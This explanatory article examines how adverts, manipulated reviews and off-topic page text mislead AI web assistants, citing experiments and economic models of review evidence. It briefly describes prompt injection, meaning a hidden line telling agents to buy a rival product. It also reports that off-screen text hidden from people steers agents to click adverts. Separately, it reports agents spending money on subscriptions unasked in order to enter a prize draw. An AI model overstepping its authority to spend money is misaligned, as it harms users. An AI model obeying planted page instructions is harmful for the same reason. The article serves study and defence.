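# How Misleading Reviews, Advertisements and Irrelevant Page Content Cause Errors in AI Web Assistants

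## How a web assistant turns pages into answers

A web assistant is a language model that searches or browses the web to answer a question or carry out a task. Some, such as the AI Overviews that Google puts above its search results, only write answers. Others operate a browser. Search Engine Journal's *How AI Agents See Your Website (And How To Build For Them)* lists Chrome's auto browse, which scrolls and clicks; ChatGPT Atlas, which fills in forms and completes purchases; and Perplexity Comet, which does research across several tabs.

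Web assistants depend on pages that other people wrote, and a commercial page is rarely only about its subject. A page about a headlamp may also contain adverts for other headlamps, reviews that the seller paid for, and links to articles about tents. People who shop online have learned over years to skip such things, often by using visual cues such as a box at the side of the page or a small grey label above an advert. An assistant often receives the text without these cues, so it may report an advertiser's claim as a fact about the product, or buy the wrong thing.

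As Zac and Gal describe in an article on AI shopping advice, shoppers used to find reviews through a search engine, endorsements from influencers, often labeled as advertising, and product rankings on marketplaces. They could decide how far to trust each source, but an assistant combines them all into one recommendation.

### From the question to the answer

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a headlamp called the Fennel 2 will last a ten-hour night walk, and tells it to order one if so. The lamp and the shop selling it are invented. The shop's page has a specification table that lists the battery life as 6 hours. A sponsored box next to the table advertises a rival lamp, the Quarry Pro, with a battery life of 30 hours. Below these are six customer reviews and a strip headed "customers also bought".

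The assistant starts by writing search queries, seldom in the user's own words. Google calls its version "query fan-out", in which the model sends several related queries at once. In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might search "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The model added the word "best", and publishers who earn commission on sales write many pages to match that word. For the headlamp, one query might be "Fennel 2 battery life" and another "best headlamp for night hiking".

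A search engine returns a ranked list of results. Google's AI features use its ordinary search ranking systems, so whatever raises a page in normal search also makes it more likely to reach the model. The number of searches varies with the question. Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, *Web search tool*, lists one to three searches as typical for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison.

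The assistant then picks promising results and fetches the pages. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a tool that returns the full text of a page, up to any limit the developer has set. The tool sometimes returns an outdated stored copy. It also cannot handle pages that load their content with JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser. If the shop loads its reviews that way, the assistant gets the specification table but no reviews.

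Extraction turns the fetched page into the text or image the model reads. This text or image goes into the model's context window, the material it can take into account at once, measured in tokens (pieces of words). An average page takes about 2,500 tokens. According to Anthropic, basic search puts every result into the context, and much of it can be irrelevant. Newer versions of the search tool let Claude write and run a short program that filters the results first. This should help remove unrelated content, such as links to articles about tents on a headlamp page. It is less clear that it helps with adverts, because the program selects for relevance, and an advert on that page with the text "battery life: 30 hours" would seem highly relevant.

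Finally, the model writes an answer with citations or, in a browser, chooses an action such as a click, looks at the resulting page, and chooses again. A citation is a weaker safeguard than it seems. If the assistant takes its battery figure from the sponsored box, its citation still leads to the Fennel 2 page, where that figure appears.

### Plain text, page code and screenshots

A page can reach the model as plain text, as some version of its code, or as a picture. *TimeWarp* (2026), a test suite for web agents, shows the same wiki home page as code, as an outline and as a screenshot. The three look surprisingly different, and each loses different cues.

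In the outline that *TimeWarp* prints, for example, the page is a list of headings and links with no trace of where they sat.

Plain text loses the most layout, but it also loses many adverts. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) replaced the reader comments on archived web pages with their own text, then ran a standard text extraction program, which kept 71.9% of the comments. They were studying how AI developers collect training data, so their figures may not carry over exactly to a live assistant. Adverts that ad networks place automatically did not come through, because their main content never appears in the scraped text. The typical flashing banner is therefore close to harmless for an assistant that reads plain text. The trouble comes from text in the body of the page, such as comments, reviews and, if the shop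 built it like any other listing, the Quarry Pro box. The word "Sponsored" may survive on a line of its own, with nothing to show which of the following lines it covers.

The page's code keeps far more detail. A browser turns HTML, the language of web pages, into a tree of nested elements called the DOM. *Build agent-friendly websites*, a developer guide by Kulikowski and More, explains that if a "Buy Now" button sits inside a product's container, an agent assumes the button belongs to that product. The code may also label the container as an advert. But HTML can be very long. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single form field, "Total Weight (kg)", can take over 100 lines. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) rules out full HTML for its tests because of its cost and because it quickly fills the context of many models.

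Many browser agents therefore read the accessibility tree, an outline that browsers produce for screen readers. It gives each element's role and name, and it reduces the weight field to a few lines. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) defines it as the part of the DOM that is "relevant and functional for content presentation". A real sample in *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) is a run of entries such as a link named "SALES" and a heading named "Dashboard", without colour or position. The Fennel 2 page might come out like this:

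```
heading 'Fennel 2 headlamp'
StaticText 'Battery life: 6 hours'
StaticText 'Waterproof to 2 metres'
link ''
StaticText 'Battery life: 30 hours'
button 'Add to basket'
button 'Add to basket'
```

*Region4Web* (2026) describes one way the sponsored box can disappear. BrowserGym, a toolkit for building web agents, deletes wrapper elements that have no properties of their own, which collapses the content they grouped into a flat list. *Region4Web* instead keeps a wrapper if it holds at least two branches of visible content. The "Sponsored" tag can disappear separately, because the accessibility tree omits anything marked "aria-hidden", an instruction to screen readers to skip it, even when it is visible on screen (*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, 2026). The empty link is the rival's picture, which carries the name Quarry Pro only as part of the image. Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025),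 in *Machine-Readable Ads*, cite a finding that over half of banner adverts lack meaningful text labels.

A screenshot keeps the box, the shading and the grey word. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers and phones, uses only screenshots in its main results because any platform can supply them. A screenshot in principle gives the model every cue a person has, but the label may be only a few pale pixels, and the model still has to work out which products it covers. A label at the top of a long strip also scrolls out of view. Kulikowski and More note that a picture of a button does not show where the button leads. They write that modern agents combine code and screenshots, using the code to list what can be clicked and the screenshot to see how items are grouped. This should recover some of what each form loses alone.

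### Adverts, manipulated reviews and off-topic text

Adverts range from obvious to disguised. A banner is a picture or animation that links to the advertiser. A sponsored listing looks like the search results or products around it, except for a sponsored label, which shows that someone paid for its position. An advertorial is an advertisement written and laid out to look like an article. An affiliate article ("the nine best headlamps") may be sincere, but its publisher earns a commission when readers buy through its links.

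Advertorials can mislead an assistant because they show the same signs of credibility as honest pages. To find them, *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) collected 186,000 advert links in a study of news outlets and searched the linked pages for typical parts: testimonials, user comments, customer reviews and legal disclaimers. The disclaimer may be the only honest statement of who paid for the page, but a length limit can cut it off if it appears at the bottom of a long page.

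A manipulated review is one that somebody has invented, paid for or altered to change how people judge a product. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* describes the usual trade, in which brokers sell reviews to businesses in private social media groups and some businesses offer customers gift cards for praise. It also cites The Transparency Company, a maker of detection software, which examined 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services and judged nearly 14% of them likely fake.

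US law gives a more exact idea of what counts. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), from the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, took effect on October 21, 2024. It forbids businesses to write, sell or knowingly buy reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what happened when they did. It also bans:

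- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, or negative
- reviews by a company's own officers or managers that do not disclose the connection
- passing off a review site that the company controls as independent
- hiding reviews because they are negative while presenting the rest as most or all of those submitted

According to FTC staff guidance, a business may still reward customers for reviews if it does not require a particular sentiment. A shop that only hosts reviews does not have to check whether they are genuine. Penalties can exceed $53,000 per violation (National Law Review, *Seeing Stars*, 2026), but enforcement was slow to start. In an early case, the FTC alleged that TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, relied on reviews by its own employees and vendors and offered customers free products or discounts for five-star reviews. The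 final order requires the company and its two principals to pay $750,000.

The law helps an assistant only indirectly. A page doesn't show that a reviewer got a refund in exchange for five stars, and it doesn't include reviews the seller has hidden, whatever format the assistant receives the page in.

Irrelevant content can mislead an assistant even when nobody wrote it to deceive. Links to related articles, comment threads and pop-ups asking for an email address are distractors, meaning text or page elements that do not bear on the user's question but may affect the answer. Text about another model of the same product is probably the most misleading kind, since it shares the brand and vocabulary and may be true of the other model. Sellers can exploit this by moving old reviews onto a new product. The FTC proposed to ban that practice where the products differ substantially, but left the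 ban out of the final rule.

### Four errors from one page

Two of the six reviewers of the Fennel 2 wrote that it "lasts all night", and the seller refunded both in return for five stars. A third repeated the maker's claim that the lamp is waterproof to 2 metres. A fourth complained about the strap of the older Fennel 1. The last two were ordinary buyers who got about five hours of light.

**The assistant mistakes the rival's battery life for the product's.** In the flattened outline above, two battery figures follow one product name. An assistant that takes the second figure, which is the rival's, tells the user that the Fennel 2 runs for 30 hours, and orders it. The walker's light goes out after six hours. The error arose during extraction, and a better extraction program could have prevented it.

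**The assistant presents fake reviews as common opinion.** It writes that "users say it lasts all night". No extraction program could have flagged the two reviews that say this, because nothing on the page marks them as fake. The assistant could have noticed that they contradict the specification table and the two ordinary buyers, but that requires judging how much a review should count.

An assistant can mistake a repeated claim for confirmation. Suppose a manufacturer's table lists a lamp as waterproof to 2 metres, and a reviewer copies the claim without ever putting the lamp in water. The assistant then reports that customers confirm the manufacturer's claim. Sources are independent when their errors do not share a cause, but here any error in the table also appears in the review. Running ten searches instead of one makes the problem worse, since affiliate articles may copy the same table.

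**The agent clicks the advert.** The outline holds two buttons named "Add to basket", and the first belongs to the Quarry Pro. Nitu and colleagues asked agents to take out subscriptions on a copy of an Austrian newspaper's site. The agents ignored side banners that were only images inside links. When the researchers laid a real button over the banners on both sides, the agents used the left one in every run. Their choices seem to have depended more on markup and position than on whether the element was an advert. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the banner in that experiment led where the user wanted to go, whereas the advert on the Fennel 2 page leads to a different lamp.

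Misleading information like this affects what the model takes to be true. In prompt injection, someone instead plants a command in a page for the model to obey, often where people will not see it. For example, a hidden line might tell AI agents to drop their task and order the Quarry Pro. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* tests attacks of this sort. A model that never obeyed a web page could still accept the 30-hour figure, and a filter that looks for commands would not catch it. The distinction is not always clear, because "buy now" is also a command and many adverts contain it.

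Zac and Gal mention that companies are experimenting with adverts sold by the assistant's own operator. These differ from adverts on other people's pages, where the assistant has to work out which text is paid for, because the operator already knows.

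## What a review or an advert is worth as evidence

Text is evidence for a claim if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

```
likelihood ratio = probability of the text if the claim is true
                   ÷ probability of the text if the claim is false
```

To revise a belief using Bayes' rule, the standard method in probability theory, a reader multiplies the odds of the claim by the ratio of how likely the text is if the claim is true to how likely it is if the claim is false. If a claim starts at even odds and the text is four times as likely when the claim is true, the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

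Irrelevant text has a ratio of 1 and should change nothing. The sponsored box on the headlamp page would advertise 30 hours of light for the Quarry Pro whether the Fennel 2 ran for six hours or sixty, so it is no evidence about the Fennel 2. If adding the box to the page changes an assistant's answer about the Fennel 2, the assistant has made a mistake.

A review also has a ratio of 1 if the seller would have bought it no matter how bad the lamp was. But readers usually can't tell which reviews a seller bought, so they have to judge a mixture of honest and fake ones.

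### Ten positive reviews

The value of a mix of honest and fake reviews as evidence depends heavily on how the fake ones came to be posted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Honest reviews are positive 80% of the time if it is good and 30% if it is bad. Fake reviews are always positive. The product has ten reviews, all positive.

If each review is fake with probability one half, independently of the others, the calculation is:

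```
one positive review, if good:  0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90
one positive review, if bad:   0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65
ratio for one review:          0.90 / 0.65 ≈ 1.38
ratio for ten reviews:         (0.90 / 0.65)^10 ≈ 26
probability that it is good:   26 / (26 + 1) ≈ 96%
```

Now suppose there is a one-half chance that all ten reviews come from a single campaign, and otherwise all ten are honest:

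```
ten positive reviews, if good: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8^10 ≈ 0.554
ten positive reviews, if bad:  0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3^10 ≈ 0.500
ratio for ten reviews:         0.554 / 0.500 ≈ 1.11
probability that it is good:   1.11 / (1.11 + 1) ≈ 53%
```

Any single review has the same chance of being fake in both cases, and one positive review would raise the probability that the product is good to 58% in either. But if the reviews may come from one campaign, ten positive reviews are weaker evidence than one. Ten honest reviewers would all praise even a good product only about 11% of the time, so unanimous praise mostly points to a campaign, and the reader should now be about 95% sure that there was one.

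Whether reviews are independent therefore matters more than how many there are. A hundred positive reviews that might share one author would leave the probability at almost exactly 50%. Later experiments test how models treat several web pages that agree.

With nine positive reviews and one negative, the campaign is impossible under these assumptions, and the probability that the product is good rises above 99.9%. In practice, a negative review doesn't rule out a campaign, because sellers can leave a complaint or two among the fakes.

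### Why fakes work on suspicious readers

Economists have worked out the single-review case in general. Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), measure a product's quality by the share of honest reviewers who would rate it well, θ. The reader starts with an expected value for θ, written E[θ], and a variance, Var(θ), which is larger the less sure the reader is. The reader also thinks that the review is genuine with probability q. A genuine review is positive with probability θ, and a fake one is always positive. After one positive review, expected quality rises by:

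```
q × Var(θ) / (1 − q × (1 − E[θ]))
```

This is above zero whenever q is. A fake review tells the reader nothing, and a genuine one is good news. Neither lowers the estimate, so even a reader who strongly suspects a fake should think slightly better of the product.

A positive review has less effect on a reader who suspects it is fake. A reader who at first finds every value of θ equally likely expects θ to be 50%. A positive review raises that estimate to 67% if the reader is certain it is genuine, 56% if they give it a one in two chance of being genuine, and 51% if they give it a one in ten chance. The effect is also larger for readers who know little about the product, because they have the most to learn.

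Akesson and colleagues add that more positive reviews raise the estimate further. This is true if the reviews are independent, as in the 96% calculation, but not if one campaign may have produced them all.

In the model, a review is also equally likely to be fake whether the product is good or bad, but the paper cites evidence that sellers of worse products fake more reviews. If 20% of a good product's reviews and 80% of a bad one's are fake in the invented example, the probability that a review is positive is 0.84 for the good product and 0.86 for the bad one. The ratio falls just below 1, so a positive review becomes very weak evidence against the product.

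### An experiment with 10,000 shoppers

The paper also reports an experiment funded by Which?, a British consumer group. In February 2020 the researchers asked a nationally representative sample of 10,000 UK adults to shop on a site resembling Amazon. Each person chose headphones, dash-cams or cordless vacuum cleaners and then saw five products of that type at the same price. Which? had tested all five and classed one as a "Best Buy" and one as a "Don't Buy", but the site did not show these verdicts. Participants could win the product they picked, which gave them a reason to choose well.

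The researchers assigned people at random to six versions of the site, which differed mainly in how they presented the "Don't Buy" product:

| What shoppers saw | Chose the "Don't Buy" | Chose the "Best Buy" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest ratings and reviews | 10.5% | 28.3% |
| Rating inflated to 4.8 stars | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Inflated rating and fake written reviews | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| Inflated rating and blatantly fake written reviews | 21.5% | 24.0% |
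| Inflated rating, fake written reviews and a platform endorsement | 24.7% | 24.6% |
| The same, with a warning about fake reviews | 18.9% | 23.9% |

Inflated star ratings and fake review text together more than doubled the share of people who chose the worst product. An "Amazon's Choice"-style endorsement added less than two percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some of the blatant fakes praised a face cream, and in others the reviewer admitted that the seller had offered money. A reader following the model would put q near zero and ignore them, but they worked almost as well as the subtler fakes. The experiment therefore confirms that fakes shift demand, but it doesn't show that shoppers reason in the way the model describes. Some shoppers may not have read the reviews, since those shown the blatant fakes were 3.8 percentage points less likely than the control group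 to report reading them.

The fake reviews replaced the honest ones on the product's page, so some of their effect may come from shoppers no longer seeing honest criticism. The inflated rating also moved the product up the list, which the site sorted by stars, so some of the rating's effect may come from the higher position.

To measure what the mistakes cost shoppers, the researchers showed another 1,000 people full information, including the Which? test scores, and asked what they would pay. On average, they would pay £25.78 for the best headphones and £6.49 for the worst. By this measure, inflated stars and fake text together cost shoppers about 12 cents for each dollar spent.

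The warning, a banner with tips on spotting fakes, recovered about 44% of the loss. It moved people from the worst product to mediocre ones, but did not make them more likely to find the best one.

People who distrusted Amazon's reviews were less affected by inflated stars and by the subtler fakes, as the model predicts. The size of the difference is uncertain because the baseline seems to include people who saw the warning. The comparison covers 9,643 people, but the five groups without a warning had only 8,326. Frequent Amazon users were more affected than others.

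All of this describes people who had to choose something and were not spending their own money. A model reading the same page could do better or worse than they did.

### Sellers adapt to suspicion

Fake reviewers can also adapt to their readers. *Fake reviews and naive consumers* (Knapp, 2026) models a fake reviewer who faces both naive readers, who believe every review, and aware readers, who allow for fakes. An aware reader estimates a product's quality as a weighted average of the review's rating and the average quality of such products. If the average quality is 50 out of 100, a review gives 90, and there is a 60% chance that the review is fake, the reader should expect a quality of 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 90 = 66.

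In the model's equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy, fake reviews blend in with real ones. The most extreme praise would impress naive readers but make aware readers suspicious. As more readers become aware, fakes spread over a wider range of ratings. The remaining naive readers benefit because the fakes exaggerate less, while aware readers lose because moderate reviews become less reliable. Honest reviewers who want to help buyers may even understate the quality of a very good product to avoid looking fake.

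A rule such as "ignore five-star raves" would therefore probably become less useful if many assistants adopted it. Ignoring all reviews has a drawback too. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, a study of fake reviews on Amazon, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) point out that distrust of ratings causes shoppers to miss good products.

### What an advert can tell a reader

Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, argued that adverts have some value as evidence even though the advertiser gains from a sale, and that this value depends on what a buyer can check. Buyers can inspect "search qualities", such as the style of a dress, before they pay, but they can judge "experience qualities", such as the taste of canned tuna, only by using the product. A shop gains little by lying about a search quality, because the customer will notice and leave, although it can get away with exaggerations too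 small to make the trip feel wasted.

For experience qualities, Nelson would believe an advert about what a product is for but not about how well it works. The claim that Pepto-Bismol treats upset stomachs is credible, because a false claim would attract customers who never bought the product again. But the maker would have a reason to call it the "most soothing" remedy even if it were the least soothing, so that claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and carries no information.

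On a shop's page, a price of £29 is strong evidence of what the item costs, because the buyer will see the real figure at the checkout. "The best headlamp for night hiking" is evidence of almost nothing. A crossed-out "was £60" is weaker evidence than the current price, because the buyer has no easy way to check it. Nelson noted that the price adverts the Federal Trade Commission found deceptive in early 1965 all concerned details that buyers would not discover before paying, such as inflated "regular" prices. A battery life figure is precise, but a buyer can test it only by using the lamp.

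If an agent pays without comparing the checkout price with the advertised price, the shop has less reason to advertise accurately.

Nelson also argued that an advert can be informative simply because it exists. Milgrom and Roberts formalised this idea in 1986. Erdem, Keane and Sun (2008) summarise the reasoning in *A Dynamic Model of Brand Choice*: good products earn more repeat sales, so an advert that wins a first sale is worth more to the maker of a good product. Suppose, with invented figures, that an advert costs £1,000 and attracts 100 buyers, each worth £5 in profit per purchase. The maker earns £1,500 if the product is good and everyone buys it twice more, but only £500, less than the advert cost, if it is bad and nobody returns. Only the good product is worth advertising, so the advert signals quality.

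An advert stops signalling quality if first sales alone cover its cost, which is more likely when adverts are cheap or margins are high. The risk of losing repeat sales can also do little to deter a bad seller when people buy the product once in ten years, and headlamps are closer to that case than tuna is. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2007) also surveys a tradition in economics that sees advertising as persuasion rather than information.

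Good evidence for signalling is rare, but *Does Advertising Serve as a Signal* (Sahni and Nair, 2016) found some on Zomato, a restaurant search app. The experiment showed adverts for more than 600 restaurants to about 200,000 users in 13 Asian cities, and randomly varied whether the app labelled them as adverts. The label raised calls to the restaurants by 77%. The effect was larger for restaurants with few ratings, which fits the theory, since diners know least about those.

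The rise in calls shows only that diners took the label as a good sign. There is some evidence that they were right, since restaurants that advertised during the experiment tended to receive higher ratings over the next two years than those that did not. But restaurants depend on repeat customers, so the result may not apply to a shop that sells headlamps to people who may never return. An assistant therefore has no general reason to count a sponsored label for or against a product. Experiments in simulated shops have measured how models respond to the label.

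### Three questions to ask of any passage

An assistant can rarely calculate a likelihood ratio, because nobody knows what share of the reviews on a given page is fake, but it can ask three questions to help estimate the ratio.

The assistant has to work out which product each passage describes, because a passage can be true and still be irrelevant to the question. The Quarry Pro's 30 hours and the complaint about the Fennel 1's strap do not bear on how long the Fennel 2 lasts, and checking them for accuracy would not reveal that.

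The value of a review or advert as evidence depends partly on what its author gains if readers believe it. Praise from someone who profits from a sale is weak evidence, but an admission of a fault from the same person can be strong evidence. For example, the shop's table lists the Fennel 2's battery life as 6 hours. A shop would be unlikely to print that figure if the lamp ran for ten, so the table is good evidence that the lamp will not last the walk. The motive is often hidden, as with the two reviewers who got refunds for writing "lasts all night". The assistant can then only allow for the chance that the review is fake.

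A source is worth more as evidence when it is independent of the others. The review that copies the maker's waterproofing claim adds no support for it, and software that merges repeated claims can detect some copies of this kind. The two ordinary buyers who got about five hours of light each used the lamp, and neither relied on the maker's table or the other's review, so their agreement is worth more than any number of reviews from one campaign.

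## Experiments with irrelevant text, adverts and pop-ups

In experiments, irrelevant text often changes a model's answer to a question, especially when the text contains something the model could mistake for the answer.

### How much one passage distracts a model

Freda Shi and colleagues began this line of research on large language models in 2023 with *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They added an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, and models that could solve the originals often failed to solve the altered versions.

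Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, found a way to score a single passage. They showed a model a question and one passage that did not contain the answer, and told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not answer the question. The distracting effect of a passage p for a question q is the probability that the model answers anyway:

```
DE(q, p) = 1 − probability of "NO-RESPONSE", given q and p
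```

Suppose the question is how long the Fennel 2 headlamp runs. Given a paragraph about tents, a model outputs "NO-RESPONSE" with a probability of 98%, so the paragraph's distracting effect is 0.02. Given the line about the Quarry Pro's 30 hours, the probability drops to 25%, and the distracting effect is 0.75. (These figures are invented.)

A model that ignores the instruction and answers correctly from memory also scores high, so a high score doesn't always mean that the passage misled the model. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question, since a model's memory should affect all of them about equally.

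They looked for strong distractors in two ways. One was to search Wikipedia for each question, discard every passage that contained or implied the right answer, and keep the highest-ranked passage that remained. In a variant of this, they altered the search query to steer it away from the answer while staying on the topic. The other way was to have Claude 3.5 Sonnet write misleading passages of four kinds:

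- a passage on a closely related topic
- a hypothetical situation in which the answer would be different
- a denial of a wrong answer ("it is a common misconception that...")
- a wrong answer with a hedge ("may have been...")

Ordinary search, followed by a second model that re-sorts the results by relevance, produced the strongest distractor for more questions than any other method. For about 48% of questions, though, another method produced a stronger one. Irrelevant passages near the top of the results were more distracting than those further down, and re-sorting made the top ones more distracting still. Better search may return fewer irrelevant pages, but those it does return are likely to be more misleading.

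A web assistant's input usually includes some useful text as well, so the researchers paired the right passage with either a weak distractor (a score below 0.2) or a strong one (above 0.8). They tested seven open models from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. A weak distractor lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and a strong one by 5.9 to 11.5. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, lost the least accuracy with a strong distractor, falling from 81.1% to 75.2%.

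In one example, the question was which film features the song "On the Road Again". The right passage linked the song to *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor said it was a misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The same distractor scored 1.00 for that model and only 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B, although the same passages tended to distract different models.

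The researchers trained two small Llama models to handle strong distractors, using 800 questions with five passages each. Half of the questions had one relevant passage and four strong distractors, and the other half had five distractors. On questions where no passage held the answer, these models beat both the untrained models and models trained on ordinary search results by 3.6 to 16.1 points. When the right passage was present, the results were mixed. The larger model scored 59.8% on one test set, against 63.2% for a version trained on ordinary results.

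Most of this gain probably wouldn't carry over to shopping. When no passage contains the answer, a model can only answer correctly by ignoring the passages and relying on its training. That works for a question about a famous song, but a model is unlikely to have memorised the battery life of an obscure headlamp, so it should respond that it can't answer.

### Why similar text distracts

The usual explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the parts of its input. The model scores each part by how well it matches what the model is working on, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 100%. The standard conversion, called softmax, makes each part's weight proportional to e raised to the power of its score.

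Suppose a page holds only two pieces of text. The specification "Battery life: 6 hours" scores 2 and a link about tents scores 0, so the specification gets 88% of the attention weight. If an advert that reads "Battery life: 30 hours" and also scores 2 replaces the link, the specification's share falls to 50%. Real models repeat this calculation many times over thousands of tokens, and each time, text that resembles the question draws weight away from everything else. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists "attention distraction" among the problems that arise when a model combines retrieved text.

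The explanation fits the finding that highly ranked irrelevant passages distract most, since the search system ranked them by similarity to the question. But similarity can't fully explain the results, because the passages Claude wrote on closely related topics were among the weakest distractors, and hedged wrong answers were the strongest of the four kinds. A distractor apparently also has to contain something that could pass for an answer, such as the Quarry Pro's 30 hours. Amiraz and colleagues measured the models' answers, so their results can't show whether attention was the cause.

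### Adverts on a hotel-booking site

Adverts are harder to study than irrelevant passages because an advert can offer what the user wants. Researchers at the University of Applied Sciences Upper Austria tested how browser agents respond to adverts on two invented or copied sites.

In *Are AI Agents Interacting with Online Ads?*, Stöckl and Nitu (2025) built a hotel-booking site with a banner, sponsored listings and a grid of ordinary listings. They gave four agents ten tasks, such as "Book me the cheapest romantic holiday", and ran each task ten times. Three of the agents were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each running in Browser Use, an open-source tool that lets a model control a browser and relies mainly on the page's code. The fourth was OpenAI's Operator, which works from screenshots. In a second version of the site, the banner's text was part of a picture, with a clickable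 button on top.

| Clicks in 100 runs | Text banner | Sponsored listings beside it | Image banner | Sponsored listings beside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59 | 12 | 18 | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 0 | 27 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29 | 3 | 47 | 4 |
| Operator | 47 | 20 | not reported | not reported |

With the text banner, the three Browser Use agents made about three-quarters of their completed bookings through an advert. Stöckl and Nitu conclude that agents "neither ignore nor systematically avoid advertisements". They argue that agents respond to keywords and to structured facts such as prices.

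Most of these clicks weren't clearly mistakes, because the banner advertised a romantic luxury hotel in Paris and most of the tasks asked for a romantic holiday. The same hotel also appeared in the ordinary grid. When the task asked for something cheap, the agents booked a €139 country hotel instead in 90% to 100% of runs. Every version of the site had adverts, so the experiment can't show how often the agents would have chosen the Paris hotel without the banner.

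There is better evidence that the adverts affected what agents wrote. The researchers tracked ten words and phrases from the banner, including "Champagner-Empfang" (champagne reception). Claude's final answers repeated 36% of them on average, while GPT-4o's and Gemini's repeated about 12%. With the image banner, Claude often booked the Paris hotel from the ordinary grid but still cited the banner's content as a reason. Counting clicks alone would miss this influence. Gemini listed the hotel twice in six of its recommendations, as if the banner and the grid described two different hotels.

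A single keyword could also shift bookings. The researchers added a Valentine's label to the picture in one sponsored listing and repeated the two tasks that mentioned Valentine's Day. Claude's bookings of that hotel rose from 0 to 8 out of 20, and Operator's from 0 to 12. The label changed only the advert's picture, but it made the hotel look like a better match for the request.

### Adverts on a copied news site

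The second experiment used a working copy of the Austrian newspaper site where agents ignored some banners and clicked others depending on their markup. Nitu and colleagues began with 300 trials, in which the same three models each did ten tasks ten times. The tasks included taking out a subscription, looking for discount codes and summarising sports news.

In the tasks that could lead to a subscription, the Browser Use agents clicked only a "Subscribe" link at the top of the page and an "Order Now" advertising strip fixed to the bottom of the screen. Claude clicked the strip in 29 of 40 runs, Gemini in 33 and GPT-4o in 17. When the researchers removed the strip, the agents switched to the "Subscribe" link and still ignored the side banners, which led to the same subscription page.

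The researchers then tried to make the side banners more noticeable to the agents. Adding the words "Order Now" to the image produced no clicks. When they added a text description to the page's code, positioned off-screen where human visitors would not see it, every Browser Use agent clicked in 9 or 10 out of 10 runs. The same kind of description in a custom code attribute produced no clicks. An advertiser can therefore make an advert more noticeable to an agent without changing what people see.

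Agents also missed useful adverts. Nitu and colleagues put a unique offer, a combined print and digital subscription, one screen below the top of the page. None of the agents found it at first, and each chose an earlier offer that was partly relevant. When explicitly asked for discount codes, Claude found it in 8 of 10 runs, Gemini in 1 and GPT-4o in none.

The most costly error came from a prize draw. One task was to look for competitions and enter any that the agents found. The site offered people who bought a subscription a chance to win a holiday. GPT-4o and Claude bought one in all 10 runs and Gemini in 7. In the other 3, Gemini hadn't recognised the offer as a prize draw. The agents that paid had understood the advert, but they treated an instruction to enter a draw as permission to spend money. The researchers had supplied invented card details "if you need it", which may have encouraged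 this. The same agents did not buy subscriptions to read paywalled articles. Operator refused tasks that involved prize draws, and it normally asks the user to confirm a purchase.

### Why some assistants never mention the adverts

A third study seems to contradict the Austrian results. In *When Bots Browse*, the publisher ThePricer Media placed product references and links in three live web articles and asked AI assistants to read and report on them. Its main test covered ten agents and 170 combinations of agent and format. In 87.6% of the combinations, the agent did not mention the product or link.

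That figure is easy to misread because twelve of the fifteen embedding formats never produced a mention, and they account for 120 of the 149 failed combinations. According to The Pricer's *AI Agents Can’t See 87.6% of Your Website’s Commercial Content*, these formats included page metadata, code comments and product data meant for search engines, which human readers don't see either. The two tests of visible text are more relevant here. Five of the ten agents failed to mention a product recommendation in the article itself, and nine failed to mention a sponsored paragraph that JavaScript added to the page.

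The publisher's explanation for the sponsored paragraph is convincing. Most of these assistants fetched the page's original code and never ran its JavaScript, so the paragraph was missing from the text they received. The explanation works less well for the recommendation in the article, which was part of the fetched page. An assistant may have read it and left it out of its report because the user had not asked about products. One agent mentioned none of the formats when asked to read a page, but reported four of them when asked about products. The study counted mentions, so a missing mention doesn't prove that the content never reached the model.

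The Austrian agents used a browser that loaded the whole page, and many of their tasks involved buying something, which made adverts relevant. ThePricer's assistants mostly read fetched text and did not have to buy anything.

Products from the same company can also differ. Google Gemini reported and followed every planted link, while Google's AI Mode reported none of them on the same pages. The free version of ChatGPT made a different kind of error when three links failed to load, describing "probable item matches" for a page it had never opened.

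### Pop-ups

A pop-up or misleading button can cause an agent to make several kinds of error. The agent may miss something important, such as a warranty that the shop has added to the basket without asking. It may be distracted by something irrelevant, such as a pop-up advertising another lamp. Or it may understand the page and still take the wrong action, as the agents that paid to enter the prize draw did. A fuller page description might help an agent notice important details, but it would do little to prevent wrong actions on a page the agent already understands.

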